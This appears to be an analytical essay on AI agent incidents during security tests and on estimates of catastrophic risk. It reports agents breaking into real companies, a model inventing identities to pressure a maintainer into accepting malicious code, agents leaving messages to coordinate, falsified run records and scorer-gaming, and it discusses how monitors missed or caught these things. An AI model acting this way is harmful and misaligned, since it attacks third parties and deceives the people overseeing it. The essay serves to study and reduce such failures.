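Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That is convincing for the early part of each run. If an agent attacks a real company because its operators told it that everything it can reach is a simulation, it is making an honest mistake, like Christiano's assistant who buys the wrong fruit.

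The explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7 after it recognised the company as real. Anthropic says that models which kept going did so because they assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its more detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Mythos 5 is harder to classify because its false belief was also convenient, allowing it to finish the task. Anthropic thinks the model went too far, whatever it believed.

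Of the three models, only the research model clearly behaved as a system with core alignment should. It was also the newest, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that more advanced models respond better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

### Ten runs out of 122

In late July, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of harm from any of the 19 actions.

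Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. As with the ExploitGym tasks, that may have pushed it towards forbidden ones. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

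Most of the misbehaviour came from one model, Mythos 5, which misbehaved in 9 of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models misbehaved in none of their combined 44 runs.

These figures can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and deliberately allowed internet access to see the most the models could do. The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with accounts they could use, and later agents found and used them. AISI also can't say how often the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

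### Who noticed, and how late

| Incident | What the system was told to do | Wrong aim or by-product | Who noticed, and when | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Break into a practice program by a set method | Both: a by-product of pursuing a passing score | Hugging Face, within about two days; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 | Mostly, but not the exposure of private data |
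| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Find a flag in a simulated network | By-product of a false belief, then a wrong aim | Anthropic's review, on July 24 | Partly: the company can replace passwords but can't make exposed data secret again |
| Claude Mythos 5, malicious package | Find a flag in a simulated network | By-product of a false belief, though a convenient one | The package registry's security systems, within about an hour; Anthropic's review, on July 24 | Partly: the registry removed the package, but 15 systems had already run it |
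| Anthropic's research model | Find a flag in a simulated network | By-product of a false belief | The model itself, during the run; Anthropic's review, on July 24 | Unclear: Anthropic describes no lasting damage |
| AISI's tests | Solve a security challenge | By-product of pursuing the task too persistently | The project's maintainer; AISI's security team, up to three days after the first action | Yes, as far as AISI knows |

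The organisations running the tests were often slow to notice. Anthropic discovered the earliest break-ins about three months after they happened, and the two victims it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing either. A random check would probably have missed the break-ins too. The ten checkers in Yudkowsky's example could read 440 records a day, and a random sample of that size from the 141,006 records would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one of the six that showed break-ins. Anthropic found them because it knew what to look for and searched all the records.

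AISI was much faster. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the misbehaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour. But the team was relying on general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened. Until the team noticed, the maintainer had been the only obstacle to the malicious code. AISI concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

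At OpenAI, oversight failed mainly after staff had noticed the agents' behavior. An agent left the first unapproved message for other agents on May 12, and an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this activity was. They fixed the faults they knew about, and OpenAI restarted the tests. A security alert led to a wider investigation on July 19. By then Hugging Face had shut the agents out and, on July 16, disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

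A better detector would not have helped if the same people had received its warning and treated it the same way. OpenAI has therefore changed how it makes decisions as well as how it monitors. For the most serious alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### How much AI-assisted review helped

AI helped Hugging Face respond quickly to the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sorted its security alerts and helped to flag the attack. Other models then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which would usually have taken days. The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open model on its own computers instead.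 Safeguards meant to stop attackers may therefore also deprive reviewers of AI help in an emergency.

OpenAI later checked how its monitoring would have performed. It has AI systems that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use a kind of failure the monitors' designers had never seen.

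OpenAI also measured how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT can reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. If 1,000 agents would make such an attempt without these protections, to use an invented figure, a hundredfold reduction would leave 10. Ten agents would find it much harder to divide up the work as the 700 did, but one successful agent might be enough to do serious harm.

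Monitoring also depends on honest records. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it read had falsified some part of them. These cases were small trials, and the agents reasoned only about fooling the scorer, not people. But a false record meant for the scorer also misleads a human reviewer, and METR acknowledges it could have missed more skilful falsification.

### Why one failure fits both causes

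Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that investigators should trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or the interaction between them, rather than count it as evidence for one side or assume that the objective was at fault.

They call a specification defective if at least one of the courses of action that score highest under it is unacceptable. The system may still not choose that action, because training may not have taught it to maximise the score, or a safeguard may block it. A system can also fail to learn what a sound specification rewards, as in goal misgeneralisation, or learn the right behaviour and perform it badly in unfamiliar conditions.

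The Hugging Face attack involved all of these. The specification was defective because OpenAI's scorer gave full marks for a correct flag however the agent obtained it, and the agents had little reason to report that a task was impossible. Learning also contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during an earlier training run, which reinforced them. It also thinks agents trained to cooperate on some tasks carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone. The agents also acted on a false belief about the scorer, without which they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

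Suppose that an attack happens only if the task is impossible and the agent has learned never to give up. Removing either condition would have prevented the attack, so each can be given 100% of the blame. People who say that bad specification caused the attack and people who say that poor oversight let a side effect through can therefore both be right, because they are pointing to different places where someone could have stopped it.

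The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI probably needed different repairs. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the test. Better specification, in the form of a clearer prompt, might have been enough there. It would have done less at OpenAI, where the instructions already told agents to use only the intended weakness and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that rule. OpenAI is instead changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

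Sienicki and Sienicki also prove a result that bears on the claim that any error in a system's values is enough for catastrophe. If the specified score of every possible plan is within ε of its true value, the plan with the highest specified score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan available. For example, if no score is off by more than 3 points out of 100, the chosen plan is at most 6 points worse than the best one, because in the worst case the chosen plan scores 3 points too high and the best one 3 points too low.

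The guarantee requires the error to be small for every plan the system could carry out, including plans nobody has thought of. OpenAI's scorer correctly gave full marks to an agent that found the flag by the intended method, but it was about as wrong as it could be for an agent that cheated. Developers who tested the scorer only on honest attempts would have measured an error of zero.

### Consistent aims and inconsistent errors

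Another way to investigate causes is to give a model the same task many times. If it fails in the same way every time, it may be pursuing a wrong aim. If its failures vary, they look more like accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to divide errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the inconsistent part. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

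Suppose a model writes a program ten times, and six versions pass a test. Its average result is 0.6 and the target is 1, so bias² is 0.4², or 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The total error is 0.40, and the 60% of it that comes from variance is incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but still less consistent.

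Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or more inconsistent. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. But they think this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

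Their measure treats a model's error as perfectly consistent if the model never passes the programming test, because the variance is then 0, even if it wrote ten different programs that failed for ten different reasons. Bias can therefore mean either that a model has the wrong aim or that the task is too hard for it. All the models they tested are much weaker than those in the 2026 incidents.

High variance between runs doesn't rule out a wrong aim either. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the exchange of messages, and 112 of the 122 runs in AISI's tests went as intended. But in some of the runs that went wrong, the agents pursued one aim for days, recovered from setbacks and shared out the work. A developer who measured only the variation between runs might have dismissed these failures as random accidents.

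Overseers can often correct random errors by running the system again or comparing several answers, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers made errors more consistent. This works for a program that someone can test before using it, but not for an agent that acts as it goes, because an error-free second run can't undo what the first one did.

### From an incident to a catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route to one into steps: a failure has real effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and no recovery is possible. The attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had real effects and spread through several of the company's systems before people stopped it. It provides good evidence for the early steps but almost none about the later ones.

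The incidents do show that agents can do serious unrequested harm without any hostile aim, that a developer can overlook this for months, and that a company can receive a warning without anyone acting on it. They happened in tests with some safeguards off, which explains them but is no reason to think they won't recur. Developers have good reason to repeat such tests, and often will, to learn what a new model can do.

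We can learn much less from the number of incidents, because nobody knows how many went undetected. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, including how the agents' motives arose in training. Without such investigations, a rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder.

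A record without catastrophes is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. If 141,006 independent runs produce no catastrophe, the chance of one per run could still be as high as about 1 in 47,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one. The true chance in Anthropic's tests was surely far lower, but the reason to think so is that a model looking for a flag seldom has any means of ending civilisation, not that no catastrophe occurred.

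OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last one we get. That would be true if the next serious failure were too well hidden to notice or too damaging to recover from. The falsified records are a slight reason to worry about hidden failures. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened their monitoring after these incidents, which makes a repeat less likely and easier to catch.

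The incidents offer the least evidence about systems that already have core alignment, because most of the agents involved failed the test of stopping when they recognised the harm. Anthropic's research model came closest to passing. It stopped without anyone telling it to, but only after it had broken into a real company, which was soon enough only because people can repair a compromised application.

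## How much risk remains after correction

Residual risk has the same three factors as the risk of catastrophe in general, now applied to a system with core alignment and to the safeguards around it:

residual risk = P(a potentially catastrophic side effect arises) × P(every safeguard misses it, given that it arises) × P(people cannot reverse it, given that every safeguard misses it)

Two people can agree about the first probability and still be far apart on the result, as these invented figures show:

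| | Side effect arises | Every safeguard misses it | People cannot reverse it | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 5% | 8% | 0.24% |
| Pessimist | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |

The pessimist's second and third figures are each ten times the optimist's, so their estimates of residual risk differ a hundredfold. They would not find the source of this disagreement by debating how often dangerous side effects arise.

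The third factor is easy to underestimate because people recover from most accidents. But this factor covers only harms that have already got past every safeguard, and those are probably subtler and less familiar than most. A harm that nobody recognises also has longer to become permanent.

### When safeguards fail together

The second factor depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. For example, an AI critic, a human reviewer and a limit on impact might each miss 10% of the dangerous actions of an agent that runs an energy grid. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of those actions (0.1³) get past all three.

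But perhaps a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause, such as a wrong figure for the grid's capacity that all three rely on. Then 2% of dangerous actions get past all three for that reason. Each safeguard misses another 8% for unrelated reasons, and all three miss the same action this way about 0.08³ of the time, or 0.05%. In total, about 2.05% of dangerous actions get past all three, roughly 20 times as many as before.

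| | Dangerous actions that get past all three | Number of dangerous actions after which at least one miss is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.1% | 693 |
| A fifth of misses shared | 2.05% | 34 |

These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of real safeguards. If people can reverse all but 1% of the misses, 100 dangerous actions carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in the first case and about 2% in the second.

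Shared causes also change what developers should work on. If misses were independent, a fourth safeguard of the same quality would cut the fraction that gets through to 0.01%. If the fourth safeguard relied on the same wrong capacity figure, that fraction would stay just above 2%. Removing half of the shared misses would help more, cutting the fraction to about 1.05%.

Developers could look for shared causes of failure by planting dangerous actions and counting how often all the safeguards miss one. With 150 planted actions, they would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one joint miss in the second case, but only a 14% chance in the first. However, people can plant only the dangers they have thought of, and safeguards are most likely to all miss the ones they haven't. The people who receive the alarms can also be a shared cause of failure, as they were at OpenAI.

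### Which alignment techniques fail together

Developers face the same problem when they try to achieve core alignment in the first place. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined which techniques are likely to fail together. In their example, ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and 10% if they always coincide.

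They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat several of them at once. They ran no experiments, and judged each pairing from how the technique works and from earlier research. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: rewarding answers that human raters prefer, rewarding answers that another AI prefers, and *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The other four were:

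- debate
- *representation engineering*, which finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty
- *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a task among AI assistants and developers train a better assistant on the combined result
- *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
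|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities jump suddenly or become extreme | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
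| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt have almost the same weaknesses. AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation may fail in the same six conditions, and human ratings may fail in five of them. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai want more research on combining them, but nobody yet knows whether debate can be built into the training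 of leading models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses but are expensive, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than companies to pursue them.

They also conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one whose weaknesses other techniques share. For example, a first safeguard might miss 10% of dangerous actions. If a second misses only 5%, but the first misses all of those too, 5% get through both. If the second instead misses 30%, independently of the first, only 3% get through.

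The shared-failure calculation can't get a figure from this study, because the study counts a technique as vulnerable if its chance of failing under a condition is more than negligible. That could mean 2% or 90%, and nobody knows how likely the conditions are. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't entirely consistent. In their table, iterated amplification is not at risk from faking or collusion, but in their discussion they say that AIs working on different parts of a task might do both.

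They also left out monitoring and other safeguards that work on a finished system, which matter most once developers have core alignment. Faking and collusion would then be much less of a concern. But an aligned system could still become more capable than its reviewers, or propose work that is as hard to evaluate as it is to do. Those two conditions could cause several kinds of review to fail at once.

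### Whether safeguards make the eventual failure worse

A safeguard may reduce the number of failures but make the remaining ones harder to reverse. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death.

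Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

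Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that few people will accept, that we should not provide safety measures. They ask which premise to reject.

The product formula shows how the argument could be right in a particular case. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the share of dangerous side effects that get through from 10% to 1%. Reassured developers then build a more powerful system, and the share of missed side effects that people can't reverse rises from 2% to 50%. The product of the second and third factors rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, so the risk more than doubles if the first factor stays the same.

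Optimists reject the first premise. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year, the chance of any failure ever occurring is only about 19%. But if the damage a failure would do doubles every year, each year's expected damage stays about the same, so safety has to improve faster than the danger grows for expected damage to fall. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and because near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, while a powerful system can do great damage without precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, the danger would sometimes exceed what the safeguards could handle.

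They concede, though, that their argument weakens if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be. A climber who is already high enough to die in a fall gains nothing by falling sooner. If the limit is extinction, delaying the failure of a system that could already cause extinction doesn't make the failure worse, and gives people more time to prevent it.

Another reply challenges the second premise by arguing that people can soften the fall. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is much harder to undo than to cause, just as a ripple in a pond is easier to make than to cancel. But they accept that some measures can both help prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the cliff would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. A limit on an AI system's impact is more like these handles than like chalk, provided it still works when the system becomes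 more powerful.

The third premise compares only first failures, and critics can object that total harm matters more. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters are inevitable. If the attack on the village would have led the town to protect itself, saving the village might lead to more deaths.

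Unlike a climber who falls and has to start again from the ground, developers keep their models and knowledge after a failure. Unless early failures make people slow down or learn, withholding safeguards only adds early deaths to later ones. Yet Cappelen and colleagues doubt that institutions could apply the lessons of failures fast enough. If they are right, there is less to gain from failing early. Their argument is strongest against safeguards that make a system look safe enough to attract more investment without preventing its worst failures.

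### What the published estimates measure

As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity. Researchers instead give their personal best guess, often called *p(doom)*, of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. These guesses cover different events and depend on different assumptions.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, broke his estimate into six steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

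| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't, and still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
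| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

In "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps and estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The fifth step comes closest to measuring whether people could correct a failure. Even after AI had caused $1 trillion of damage, he gave people a 60% chance of stopping the process before it disempowered nearly everyone.

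He warned against relying on the exact result. People may give the later steps too low a probability because they don't fully imagine how bad things would already be if the earlier steps had happened. Adding steps also tends to lower the product. And a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, so the product is a lower bound even for this type of catastrophe.

Christiano has given several figures for different events. The 10% he gave AI Impacts in 2019 was a share of the future's expected value, not an ordinary probability. He reasoned partly that only a few things can each destroy 10% of that value, because otherwise there would be little left to lose. A commenter on Rohin Shah's newsletter compared this to someone falling from a 90-storey building, whose expected future value lies mostly in the case where a net is waiting below, even though a net is unlikely.

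Christiano gave a fuller set of guesses in 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from systems that those systems build later. He put the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. This includes the 22% for takeover, a 9% chance that most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance of some other lasting mistake, such as a permanent dystopia. He said his answer to such questions might be 33% one day and 66% the next. His September 2026 warning about near-term loss of control suggests he may now be more worried.

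Around 2019, Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at about 90%, even without extra work by people concerned with the long-term future. Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Shah still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but probably wouldn't happen.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, was within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on p(doom) hosted by PrivacyTools. Some researchers gave very high figures, which raised the mean.

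| Estimate | Event | Deadline or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2019 | Loss of the future's expected value because AI isn't trying to do what people want | None stated | 10% of the value |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | None stated | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
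| Shah, around 2019 | Existential catastrophe from AI | No extra work by people concerned with the long-term future | About 10% |
| Shah, 2025 | Catastrophic misalignment | None stated | Less likely than not |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median 5% |

None of these estimates assumes that developers have solved core alignment, so none measures the risk that would remain if they had. Carlsmith's estimate covers systems that seek power because their objectives are flawed. Solving core alignment would remove most of that risk and most of Christiano's 22%.

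Christiano's 46% estimate for irreversible damage includes 24 percentage points without an AI takeover, and that part comes closer to the risk that remains after correction. If there is a 78% chance of no takeover, the chance of irreversible damage in those cases is 24/78, or about 31%. But that figure includes wars and unwise political decisions, which aren't side effects of an AI system's task. Avoiding a takeover is also not the same as achieving core alignment, because badly aligned systems might fail to take over.

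Some of the other figures are easier to compare after an adjustment. Carlsmith's original 5% allows for a 35% chance that the systems he worries about would not be possible by 2070. Assuming they will be possible raises his estimate to about 8%. If he still put the chance that they would be possible at 65% in 2022, the same adjustment raises his later estimate to more than 15%, which is not far from Christiano's 22% for takeover. Christiano's 10% of the future's value can't be turned into a probability in a similar way, because the conversion depends on how valuable he thinks the future would be in each case.

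### Which factor divides the forecasters

Carlsmith and Shah differ partly over how likely AI is to want power. In his conversation with 80,000 Hours, Shah accepted that developers might accidentally train models to deceive them. But he expects training on tasks that last a week or a month to mostly teach models to cheat for a high score over that period, whereas a plan to take over the world needs a much longer-term goal. For systems without core alignment, this is a disagreement about the first factor.

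One commenter's main objection to Carlsmith's report in 2021 was that correction would be much easier than Carlsmith assumed, because a dangerous system would not appear in isolation. On this view, catastrophe requires either that many systems keep up a coordinated deception for a long time, which would be a severe kind of shared failure, or that one system improves extremely fast.

Speed matters to Shah too. In his newsletter, he explains that his 90% figure depended on expecting AI to improve gradually, so that people would see problems in advance and fix them. If AI instead made a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was much less sure of this figure. The two figures are consistent only if he put the chance of a sudden jump at no more than about one in seven. Someone who shared all his other views but thought a jump had a 50% chance would have put the overall risk at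 35% or more. A jump would leave people less time to find a dangerous side effect as well as a hostile system, so this disagreement would remain even if core alignment were solved.

Christiano and a more pessimistic reader of his 2023 figures disagreed about how likely things were to go badly if nobody made an effective effort to prevent a takeover. The reader put the chance at 95% or more. Christiano guessed that with no effort at all, the 15% risk from systems that humans build would rise to about 50%. So they differed mainly over how serious the underlying problem is, although Christiano also expected ordinary precautions to remove more than two-thirds of the risk.

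Christiano and Critch disagree most about what people would do about a slow decline. Critch's figures imply a 77% chance of extinction if humanity keeps control of the first AGI systems. Christiano's imply about a 12% chance that most people die if there is no takeover. The events and deadlines don't match exactly, but a gap this large probably reflects a real disagreement. Critch expects a small minority to keep a harmful economy running after others have recognised the danger, so even perfect detection of the harm would not reassure him.

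Shah has a milder version of this worry. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI speeds up AI research, it should speed up technical safety research about as much, because the two kinds of work are similar. Governance takes different skills, and he doubts that most governments will be willing to use AI to keep up. Reviewers might then find a dangerous side effect in time but have nobody able to act on their warning.
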